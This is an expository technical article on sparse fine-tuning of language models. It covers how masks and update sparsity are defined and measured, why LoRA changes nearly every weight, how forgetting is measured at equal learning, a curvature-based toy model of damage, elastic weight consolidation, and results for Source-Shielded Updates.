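# Sparse fine-tuning: forgetting, robustness and interference between tasks

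## What a sparse update is and how forgetting is measured

Sparse fine-tuning methods adapt a trained neural network to a new task by changing only a small share of its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Most current work concerns large language models, which have billions of weights. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, from which it picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as medical exam questions or well-written answers to instructions. Full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change, usually makes the model better at the new task but often makes it worse at things it could do before. Researchers call that loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

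Sparse methods change only a few weights, in the hope that this leaves more of the old model intact and that changes learned separately for different tasks interfere less when combined in one model. Neither is true by definition, and testing them takes care because "a small change to the model" can mean several things.

### Masks, density and update sparsity

Write $\theta^0$ for the pretrained weights and $\theta^1$ for the fine-tuned ones. The difference $\Delta = \theta^1 - \theta^0$ is the weight change, also known as the task vector. A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per weight, that fixes which weights may change:

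$$\theta^1 = \theta^0 + m \odot \Delta$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask leaves the corresponding weight at its pretrained value. The density is the share of ones in the mask, so 10% density means 90% sparsity. Ansell, Vulić and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models*, store the same update more compactly, as a list of positions and a list of amounts to add there.

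During training, the mask multiplies the gradient, which measures how quickly the training error would rise or fall as each weight increases. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, write one training step as $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, m_i \, g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Training this way generally gives a different result from training every weight and undoing most of the changes afterwards, because the free weights adapt to the others being frozen.

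The density of a mask is the fraction of weights that it allows training to change. If a toy model has ten weights and the mask frees the second, fifth and ninth, the density is 30%. Update sparsity is the fraction of weights that have the same value before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as $1 - \lVert\theta^1 - \theta^0\rVert_0 / n$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts non-zero entries and $n$ is the number of weights. If training moves the toy model's second weight from −0.20 to −0.26 and its fifth from 0.40 to 0.43, while the ninth drifts up and then returns to its starting value, two of the ten weights have changed and the update sparsity is 80%. The paper also cautions that a sparse update does not produce a sparse model. The toy model still uses all ten weights after training.

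Methods differ in how they pick the mask. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, use the simplest method, which is to select each weight at random with a fixed probability. Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse High Rank Adapters*, try several options, including one that collects gradients on a small sample of data and trains only the 1–2% of weights with the largest gradients. Ansell and colleagues describe an older method that runs full fine-tuning once, then fixes the mask to the weights that changed most. Their own method updates the mask during training, dropping weights that have barely changed and adding others with large gradients. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the model's earlier training data instead of the new data. They score each weight by its size times the strength of the signals reaching it on 500 samples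 of the earlier data, add up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, and freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals.

### Four ways for a change to be small

A weight can change at one training step and not at the next, so the share of weights that change in a single step can differ from the share that change over a whole run. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, about 7% of the weights changed between one saved checkpoint and the next. By the end, 20% differed from their starting values, and another 8% had received updates that cancelled out.

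Both counts also depend on how the computer stores numbers. Many models use a 16-bit format, BF16, that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. A weight near 0.01 has to move by roughly 0.00004, about 1/256 of its size, before its BF16 value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied reinforcement learning, where the model trains on rewards instead of example answers. A typical step there is around 0.000003. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% looked unchanged after rounding. If the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, these steps add up, and a dozen or so in the same direction will change the BF16 value. Without that copy, the steps are lost to rounding. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates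 Need a Noise Baseline*, ran into this by accident when a first round of full fine-tuning stored the weights in BF16 and 77–98% of them never changed. In the later runs, with 32-bit storage, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

Measured sparsity also depends on the threshold for counting a weight as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal when they differ by no more than 0.00001. For one of their published models, this gives an update sparsity of 81%, while a much stricter threshold gives 52%. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test suited to BF16, a number format whose values are spaced further apart for large weights than for small ones. It still finds far more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so the sparsity there isn't only an artefact of the threshold. Even so, any sparsity percentage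 should come with its number format and tolerance.

Whether an update is sparse and whether it has low rank are unrelated. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 0.1% non-zero entries, yet its rank is 1,000, the maximum. If every entry were one instead, the rank would be 1. The sparse changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had more than 99% of full rank.

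"Rank" is ambiguous in practice because almost any real weight change has full rank in the strict sense, so researchers use looser measures. Altaf applied several to the same full fine-tuning update. Counting every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest gave 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% for random noise. Stable rank, which divides the total squared strength of all directions by the squared strength of the strongest, was 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise. Both figures are correct because the update had a few strong directions and a great many weak ones.

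The last property of an update is its size, usually measured as the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes). Moving 10,000 weights by 0.001 each gives a length of 0.1, and so does moving a single weight by 0.1. Xu and Zhang found that, for random masks on the OPT family of language models, sparser masks led to solutions farther from the pretrained weights. With only 0.001% of the weights free, the largest model averaged 75.2 across eleven language tasks, against 75.8 for full fine-tuning, but the sparsest masks needed learning rates as high as 0.1, at which other methods diverge. Length alone is a poor measure of how much the model's behavior changes, because a movement that has a large effect in one weight can have none in another.

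### LoRA trains few numbers and changes nearly all of them

The most popular cheap alternative to full fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and it is easy to mistake for a sparse method. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is small, often between 8 and 64, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. LoRA trains $mr + rn$ numbers, while full fine-tuning trains $mn$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the full 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trained numbers on the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3.

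But multiplying two thin matrices produces a full one. If $B$ is the column (1, 2, 3) and $A$ is the row (2, −1, 1), then

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 & 2 \\ 6 & -3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The six trained numbers have changed all nine entries of the matrix. In the larger example, 131,072 trained numbers change essentially all 16.8 million weights once the product is added to the matrix. Bhardwaj and colleagues care about this because a phone that switches between LoRA adapters has to rewrite the whole matrix each time, whereas a masked update overwrites only 1–2% of it.

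A mask that also trained 131,072 numbers would leave the other 99.2% of the entries unchanged, and its change could have any rank up to 4,096, whereas the rank of LoRA's change can't exceed 16. So an experiment showing that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning is evidence about low-rank changes, and applying it to sparse changes would need further argument.

### Measuring what a model has lost

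Researchers do not agree on a definition of forgetting. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that define it as drift in the weights and others that define it as falling performance on earlier tasks. Drift is a poor measure for judging sparse updates, because the question is whether one kind of drift does less harm than another. The useful definition here is the loss of an ability the model had before fine-tuning, measured on tasks outside the new training data.

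Most studies measure forgetting by running a set of benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Three common multiple-choice benchmarks are HellaSwag (pick the plausible continuation of a described event), WinoGrande (work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science). Yamaguchi and colleagues test much more widely, including chat, instruction-following and safety, which matters because a model can keep its common sense while getting worse in these other areas. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that a model specialized for code might answer a question about who was president of the US and then add program code. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem, which suggests that some measured forgetting is a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

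Perplexity on general text is a more sensitive measure of forgetting than benchmark accuracy, because it can change even when no benchmark answer does. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. However, a rise in perplexity isn't enough to tell which ability got worse.

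When a model learns several tasks in a row, researchers often report backward transfer. For each earlier task, they take the accuracy at the end of the sequence and subtract the accuracy right after the model learned that task, then average the differences. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on task A and rises from 75% to 79% on task B, backward transfer over these two tasks is (−10 + 4) / 2 = −3 points. Sanati and colleagues object that such scores blend real losses with gains from new learning, as in this example, where the gain on task B partly offsets the ten-point loss on task A.

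Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single benchmark. If a model answers 15 of 100 questions correctly before training but not after, and 15 others correctly only after, its average doesn't change. Harmon and colleagues therefore track individual questions, counting a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer (a narrower use of the term). They also correct for chance, because a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training will appear to have forgotten a quarter of them.

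### Comparing methods at equal learning

A method that learns nothing forgets nothing. Setting the mask to all zeros gives perfect retention, so a retention score means little until the new-task score stands next to it. Here are some invented numbers:

| Model | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40 | 60 |
| Dense update, full run | 70 | 52 |
| Sparse update, full run | 48 | 58 |
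| Dense update, stopped early | 48 | 59 |

In this made-up case, the full sparse run lost 2 points and the full dense run lost 8, but the sparse run also learned much less. When the dense run reached the same score of 48 on the new task, it had lost only 1 point, so the sparse method is worse at the only level where the two can be compared. A fair comparison uses learning-forgetting frontiers, which show the best retention of old abilities that a method can reach at each level of new-task performance.

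Published results often don't show whether a sparse method forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn the same amount. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues trained a small model on medical exam questions and measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on trivia. Their sparse method gained 2.5 points on the exam and stayed within about 1 point of the original model on both measures. LoRA and full fine-tuning gained more on the exam but also drifted further from the original on those measures. These figures alone don't show whether a full fine-tuning run stopped at a 2.5-point gain would have drifted further than the sparse one.

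Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) give the classic statement of the trade-off between learning and forgetting in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They ask whether LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the new task and still forget less, because they consider it trivial that a model which changes less will forget less. They trained the 7-billion-weight model Llama 2 on code and on mathematics for many durations, with LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and plotted learning against forgetting for each run. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

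Biderman and colleagues conclude, with caveats, that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics. After training on programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs (0.498 against 0.497), and forgot less. After training on mathematical web text, full fine-tuning reached 0.293 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, against at most 0.203 for LoRA, while their scores on the old tasks were nearly the same (0.613 and 0.616).

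*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two methods at equal new-task accuracy, training a smaller model, RoBERTa, on six text classification tasks. LoRA still forgot less on all six, so the difference was not just a side effect of learning less. But with other choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate, LoRA reached almost the same accuracy on the new task and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. A fair comparison of a sparse method with full fine-tuning therefore needs a proper search over settings for both, as well as equal accuracy on the new task.

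## Why damage to old abilities depends on which weights move and how far

Requiring equal learning also makes the problem simple enough to solve by hand. The goal is to find the weight change that improves the new task by a fixed amount with the least harm to the old ones. In the simplest version of this calculation, sparsity helps only when the mask freezes the weights that the old tasks are most sensitive to. A mask that leaves too few weights free can do more harm than changing all of them.

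### The old-task loss near the pretrained weights

Let $L$ be the model's loss, or average prediction error, on the old tasks. A second-order Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights approximates how much a weight change $\Delta$ raises it:

$$L(\theta^0 + \Delta) - L(\theta^0) \approx \sum_i a_i \Delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\Delta_i \Delta_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the slope of the old-task loss in weight $i$, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. After long pretraining the model should sit near the bottom of a valley, where the slopes are close to zero and the first sum drops out. If we also assume that the weights affect the loss independently, only the diagonal entries $h_i = H_{ii}$ remain, and the damage is

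$$D \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i \Delta_i^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature of weight $i$, or how steeply the old-task loss rises when that weight moves. The formula has no separate term for the number of changed weights, so at equal curvature the damage depends only on the length of the overall change.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) express the damage as half the squared length of the weight change times the curvature along its direction. To test the role of curvature, they changed it by pretraining some models with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. After 60-million-weight models were fine-tuned on code to the same new-task loss, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 in the model pretrained this way, compared with 0.5 in one with ordinary pretraining.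 A short phase of the same procedure on a 1-billion-weight model cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics but gave no benefit after fine-tuning on music data.

The direction of a weight change can affect forgetting far more than its size. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on one task and then another. Random weight changes caused almost no forgetting, while changes from training caused a lot. Nearly 10% of the training update lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply, and they estimate that this alignment multiplied forgetting about a thousandfold. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. They argue that training on the old task leaves weight matrices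 with only a few strong directions, and that these matrices steer the new task's gradients into the subspace where the old task is most sensitive.

### Four weights and a fixed gain

Damage is smallest with no training at all, so the calculation must also include the gain on the new task. To first order, this gain is $c = \sum_i g_i \Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ and $g_i$ is the rate at which the new-task loss falls as that weight increases (the negative gradient). If $c$ is fixed and fewer weights can move, each of them has to move further.

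In a toy model with four weights, every $g_i$ is 1, the old-task curvatures are 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the new task needs a gain of $c = 1$.

| Update | Change in each weight | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step on all four | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.406 |
| Mask freezes the sensitive weight | 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Mask trains one insensitive weight | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Mask trains only the sensitive weight | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
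| Best possible dense step | 0.032, 0.323, 0.323, 0.323 | 0.161 |

Freezing the sensitive weight cuts the damage by more than half compared with training all four weights, even though the other three each move a third further. Training just one insensitive weight does more damage than training all four, because that weight has to move four times as far and damage grows with the square of the distance.

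The last row comes from minimizing $D$ while holding $c$ fixed. The solution moves each weight in proportion to $g_i / h_i$, and the damage is

$$D_{\min} = \frac{c^2}{2\sum_i g_i^2 / h_i}$$

where the sum runs over the weights that may change. Freeing another weight adds a term to the sum that is never negative, so it can't raise the minimum. Under this model, then, a dense step scaled by curvature is at least as good as any mask. The margin may be small, though, and here a well-chosen mask gets within 4% of the optimum.

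Most training doesn't scale its steps by old-task curvature, so it is more practical to compare a mask with a plain dense step. When all the new-task gradients are equal, the mask does less damage for the same new-task gain if the average curvature of the weights it trains, as a fraction of the average over all weights, is lower than its density. For a 10% mask, the trained weights must have less than a tenth of the average curvature. Suppose a tenth of the weights carry 95% of the total curvature and the mask avoids all of them. The remaining weights have about 5.6% of the average curvature, so training a tenth of all weights does less damage than the plain dense step, while training a twentieth does more.

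Comparing updates of equal length instead of equal gain can reverse the result. The plain dense step in the table has a length of 0.5. Moving one insensitive weight by 0.5 does only 0.125 damage, but it also achieves only half the dense step's gain. The same issue arises in Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, which analyzes training that estimates gradients by nudging the weights at random. They prove that a randomized step does less damage on average than an exact gradient step of equal expected squared length whenever the gradient points along above-average curvature. But much of the randomized step is perpendicular to the gradient. With ten random nudges and a million weights, their formula puts its average progress along the gradient at 0.3% of the exact step's.

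### Random masks and their learning rates

A random mask ignores curvature. Training one randomly chosen weight in the toy model causes average damage of (5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 1.625, exactly four times that of the plain dense step. When weights act independently, a random mask of density $p$ causes about $1/p$ times the damage of a plain dense step with the same gain. The learning rate also has to rise by a factor of about $1/p$, because fewer weights contribute to each step's gain.

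The learning rates that Xu and Zhang found best for random masking follow this pattern closely in one case. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model Llama 2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

| Share of weights trained | Best learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 94.7 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 95.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 95.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 95.5 |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 95.5 |

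The match is looser on their other tasks, but the direction is the same. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found a similar rise when they used reinforcement learning on mathematics and sorting problems, from 0.000001 for full training to 0.0001 at 1% density and 0.001 at 0.1%. They drew 20 random masks at 1% density that shared almost no weights, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Performance collapsed below about 0.01% density.

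Xu and Zhang explain the large learning rates with a linear regression model. They prove that as a random mask gets sparser, the curvature of the new-task loss over the trainable weights shrinks roughly in proportion to the mask's density. Lower curvature allows larger steps before training diverges, but also puts the solution further from the starting weights. The flatter landscape is that of the new task's loss, so it isn't evidence that the old tasks are safer.

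Very sparse masks can also run out of capacity as training data grows. With 1,000 training examples from a reading comprehension task, a mask that left 0.01% of a 1.3-billion-weight model trainable scored 68.8, slightly above full fine-tuning at 67.6. With the full set of about 27,000 examples, a mask of the same density scored 74.5, while full fine-tuning scored 81.2. Masks that freed whole columns of a matrix scored lower than masks that scattered the trainable weights, and their scores fell faster as the number of trainable weights shrank.

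Those experiments measured learning on the new task but not forgetting. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) measured both in a 1.7-billion-weight model that learned to recognize handwritten digits presented as text. It compared random masking with a more elaborate sparse method, RIGSA, and with QLoRA, which is LoRA on a model with compressed weights. QLoRA lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 19.9% to 14.18%, while both sparse methods caused only modest forgetting. RIGSA had no clear advantage over random masking. QLoRA learned the new task slightly better (99.46% against 98.37% for RIGSA), and its changes are low-rank, so the result doesn't show how a random mask compares with a plain dense update when both learn the new task equally well.

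### When freezing weights reduces forgetting in theory

He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, derive conditions under which freezing most weights works better than training them all. They use a linear model in which tasks share some weights and each task also has its own. They assume Gaussian inputs and noise, and measure performance by squared error. "Frozen training" changes only the task-specific weights, while "initialized training" starts from the old solution and changes all the weights. In the main case, the trainable weights outnumber the training examples, and each method makes the smallest change that fits the new data exactly.

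Frozen training forgets less when the two tasks' ideal weights are close together, relative to the size of the old task's specific weights, and when noise is low. (They find a similar condition for average error across both tasks.) They also hold the total number of weights fixed and ask how many should be trainable. With $n$ new examples, their formula for the least forgetting simplifies to

$$p^* = \frac{n+1}{1 - \sqrt{\eta/\xi}}$$

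The quantity $\xi$ is larger when the weights specific to the old task are large and the tasks are close. The quantity $\eta$ grows with noise, the size of the shared weights and the mismatch between tasks in those weights. The minimum exists only if $\xi > \eta > 0$. If $\eta$ is a quarter of $\xi$, the minimum for 100 examples is at about 202 trainable weights. With far fewer, forgetting rises sharply because a few weights must move very far to fit the data. The same thing happens in the toy model when the mask is too small.

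Forgetting in these formulas depends on distances between weight vectors, which amounts to assuming the same curvature in every direction. The theory therefore accounts for how far weights move but not for which ones are sensitive. In the accompanying tests on image classifiers, freezing reduced forgetting from 22.45 to 20.84 points when the tasks shared categories. It increased forgetting from 23.21 to 23.96 points on bird photographs that He and colleagues had corrupted to make the tasks less alike. Both effects have the predicted sign but are small. On the standard version of the first dataset, the frozen networks also learned each new task less well (57.37% against 60.72%).

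### Elastic weight consolidation replaces the mask with a penalty

A mask either freezes a weight or lets it move for free. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, attaches a spring to every weight instead, with a stiffness that depends on how much the old task needs that weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, train on the new task with an added penalty:

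$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^0_i)^2$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, an average of squared gradients that approximates the curvature near a minimum, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty protects the old task. If $F_i$ equaled $h_i$, training with the penalty would move each weight in the toy model by $g_i/(\lambda h_i)$. Setting $\lambda = 3.1$ then reproduces the best possible dense step, with damage of 0.161. A mask is the extreme case in which the penalty is infinite for moving frozen weights and zero for moving free ones.

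In the toy model, penalizing every weight equally for moving from its old value reproduces the plain gradient step. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested an equal penalty on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. It reduced forgetting but restricted the weights so much that the network couldn't learn the new task properly. When they scaled each weight's penalty by its importance, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones.

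The hard part is estimating how important each weight is. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to a network that had learned an Atari game, and noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher scores did less harm than uniform noise. But it did just as much harm as noise restricted to changes that should have been completely harmless according to the Fisher estimate. They concluded that the estimate was overconfident about which weights are unimportant. This is a serious problem for any mask that lets low-scoring weights move a long way.

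Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, traced one cause of poor protection under elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to examples the model already answers confidently. In a classifier, EWC's importance score for a weight contains the factor $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct answer. At $p = 0.99$ this factor is 0.0001, while the true curvature of the loss in that output is $p(1-p) = 0.0099$, or 99 times as large. Weights that support the model's most confident answers can therefore get almost no protection. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that the same distortion affects other kinds of loss, and removes it by dividing out the size of each example's output gradient. On one image benchmark, this raised accuracy by 2.0 points over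 standard EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

Gradient scores can also be a poor guide to which weights to train. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, trained a 3-billion-weight model on five tasks in a row, updating only 10% of the entries in LoRA's $B$ matrices. One mask selected the entries with the largest gradients on 64 general instruction examples, and the other selected the same number at random. Loss on earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.449 with the gradient mask and 0.294 with the random one, and the model forgot less with the random mask in all seven repetitions. Large gradients on general data plausibly mark weights that many tasks rely on, which EWC would protect. But the model also learned each new task slightly less well with the random mask, most of the gap came from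 the medical task, and accuracy tests were inconclusive. As with any LoRA update, the combined weight change isn't sparse.

### Where the approximation fails

**Weights interact.** The toy model ignored the off-diagonal entries of $H$, which measure how moving one weight alters the effect of moving another. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 and an interaction of −0.9, so that each can partly compensate for the other. Moving both by 0.5 does damage of 0.025, while moving only one of them by 1, for the same gain, does 0.5. A mask that freezes one of the two weights prevents this compensation, and a score that rates weights one at a time can't detect the problem. *Kronecker Factorization for Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting in Large-scale Medical Entity Linking* (2021) uses a two-weight example to show the same weakness in diagonal EWC. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations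 For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) included interactions between weights in the penalty and kept accuracy above 90% over 50 scrambled-digit tasks, well ahead of related methods.

Interactions also soften the case against random masks. With many weights and equal gain, the average damage from a random mask of density $p$ is approximately

$$D_p \approx D_{\text{dense}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,D_{\text{diag}}$$

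where $D_{\text{dense}}$ is the damage from the plain dense step and $D_{\text{diag}}$ is the part of it that comes from the diagonal entries alone. With no interactions the two are equal, which gives back the factor of $1/p$. But suppose the thousandfold alignment that Peng and colleagues estimated comes almost entirely from many weights moving together. A 1% random mask would then do only about 10% more damage than the dense step, and a 0.1% mask about twice as much. On average it still wouldn't do less. If random masks do forget less than full fine-tuning at equal learning, the reason has to lie outside this quadratic model.

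**The quadratic expansion becomes inaccurate when weights move far.** Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured loss in their 60-million-weight models. The predictions were close at small fine-tuning learning rates, but at large ones they usually overestimated the damage. They also became less accurate after longer pretraining. Fine-tuning with very sparse masks moves the model far from its pretrained weights, so the formula is least trustworthy for those masks.

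The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that, among models fine-tuned to the same training loss, those with lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities. In the toy model, by contrast, the learning rate makes no difference once the total change is fixed. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) describes a critical learning rate above which forgetting becomes catastrophic, mostly in tasks where the model has to write an answer, such as coding and following instructions. Training for longer at a lower rate recovered only part of the extra new-task gain from a higher rate. A threshold for full fine-tuning doesn't apply directly to training with a mask, which needs a higher rate to make the same progress. Some researchers predict forgetting from KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's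 output probabilities have moved, instead of from changes in the weights.

**The old-task slope may not be zero.** Pretraining pushes the average slope over all its data towards zero, but the slopes for individual abilities can be nonzero as long as they cancel out. Instruction training may also have moved the model away from the minimum of its pretraining loss. When the slope isn't zero, it affects the loss more than curvature does for small enough changes. With a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, moving a weight by 0.01 changes the loss by 0.001 through the slope and by only 0.00005 through the curvature. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) accounts for both effects, bounding the forgetting in each training step with one term proportional to the step's length and another proportional to its square. Unlike curvature at a minimum, a slope also allows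 some changes to lower the old-task loss. If the new task pushes a weight in that direction, freezing the weight gives up an improvement on both tasks.

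## Training existing weights through a fixed mask

Under the quadratic model, a fixed mask should reduce forgetting if it freezes the weights the old tasks are most sensitive to. A random fixed mask shouldn't reduce forgetting compared with a dense update that learns just as much. Experiments on language models support the first prediction, but in several of them, training with a random mask also caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

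Every weight first gets a score, which can be based on old data, new data or chance. The ranking of the scores determines which weights the mask freezes. As in ordinary training, each batch passes forward through the whole model, including the frozen weights, and backpropagation computes the gradients. The training code then multiplies the gradients by the mask, the only added step, before passing them to the optimizer, which turns them into weight changes. A frozen weight gets a gradient of zero at every step, so optimizers like Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, never build up momentum for it. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient, so frozen weights drift towards zero unless the code exempts them.

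Masking gradients this way saves almost no computing time. In one comparison by Yamaguchi and colleagues, a masked run on a 7-billion-weight model took 34,156 seconds and full fine-tuning took 34,979. Scoring the weights beforehand added about 95 seconds.

### How Source-Shielded Updates chooses what to freeze

Yamaguchi and colleagues developed Source-Shielded Updates (SSU) to teach chat models new languages from ordinary web text, because instruction data is scarce for languages such as Igbo. Web text isn't formatted as conversation, so training on it can weaken a model's ability to chat and follow instructions. They started from the 7 and 13 billion weight versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, a family of open chat models, and trained separate copies on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo.

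To find out what to protect, they first ran 500 samples of the model's original instruction data through it. The weight $\theta_{ij}$ connects input feature $j$ of a matrix to output $i$, and its score is

$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ lists the values that feature $j$ took across all the tokens in the samples. The formula comes from Wanda, a method for pruning models, which means deleting weights. Deleting $\theta_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by the weight times the feature, so the score measures how much the deletion would disturb that output.

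SSU adds up the scores in each column, $S_j = \sum_i s_{ij}$, and freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals. Here is an invented matrix with four input features:

| Input feature | Sum of weight sizes in its column | Activation norm $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ | Column score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |

SSU would freeze columns 1 and 4. A rule based only on weight size would freeze columns 1 and 3, leaving the heavily used fourth feature unprotected.

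Freezing a column fixes how the layer uses one input feature. In $Y = WX$, column $j$ of $W$ holds the weights that multiply feature $j$ in every output. Every output can still change, because each one also depends on the columns that are still training. The paper at one point describes a frozen column as leaving an output unchanged, which confuses columns with rows. The feature's values can change too, since earlier layers are also learning. The embeddings and final output layer train in full, so the 50% density applies only to the rest of the model.

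### The same density with very different forgetting

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared SSU with several other methods. Half fine-tuning, introduced in *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), freezes about half of the model by picking whole matrices at random. Gradient-mask tuning (GMT), introduced in *Enhancing Large Language Model Performance with Gradient-Based Parameter Selection* (2024), updates the weights with the largest gradients on the new data. AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA, adjusts the rank of each matrix's update during training. They also ran a control that used SSU's procedure but picked the frozen columns at random.

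The drops below are relative to the original model and averaged over four English tests of chat, instruction following and multi-step mathematics. Translation from English into the new language is scored out of 100.

| Method | Drop in chat and instruction following, 7B | Same, 13B | Safety score, 7B | Translation into new language, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.851 | 20.1 |
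| Full fine-tuning | 34.1% | 32.3% | 0.797 | 30.7 |
| GMT | 27.7% | 26.3% | 0.795 | 30.9 |
| Random columns | 18.2% | 16.0% | 0.835 | 30.2 |
| HFT | 18.0% | 15.1% | 0.826 | 29.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 9.0% | 6.1% | 0.824 | 19.9 |
| SSU | 5.9% | 4.7% | 0.850 | 31.0 |

GMT, HFT and SSU all update about half of the weights at a time, yet at 7B their losses range from 27.7% to 5.9%, so the number of trainable weights can't explain the difference. GMT's selection changes during training, so over a whole run it can update far more than half of the model. But HFT and SSU both keep their masks fixed, and HFT still lost three times as much as SSU.

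The control that froze random columns separates the benefit of freezing half the model from that of choosing the half well. It closed slightly more than half of the gap between full fine-tuning and SSU, and using old data to pick the columns closed the rest. Freezing the columns with the largest weights did worse than freezing random ones, with a 23.0% drop for the 7B model.

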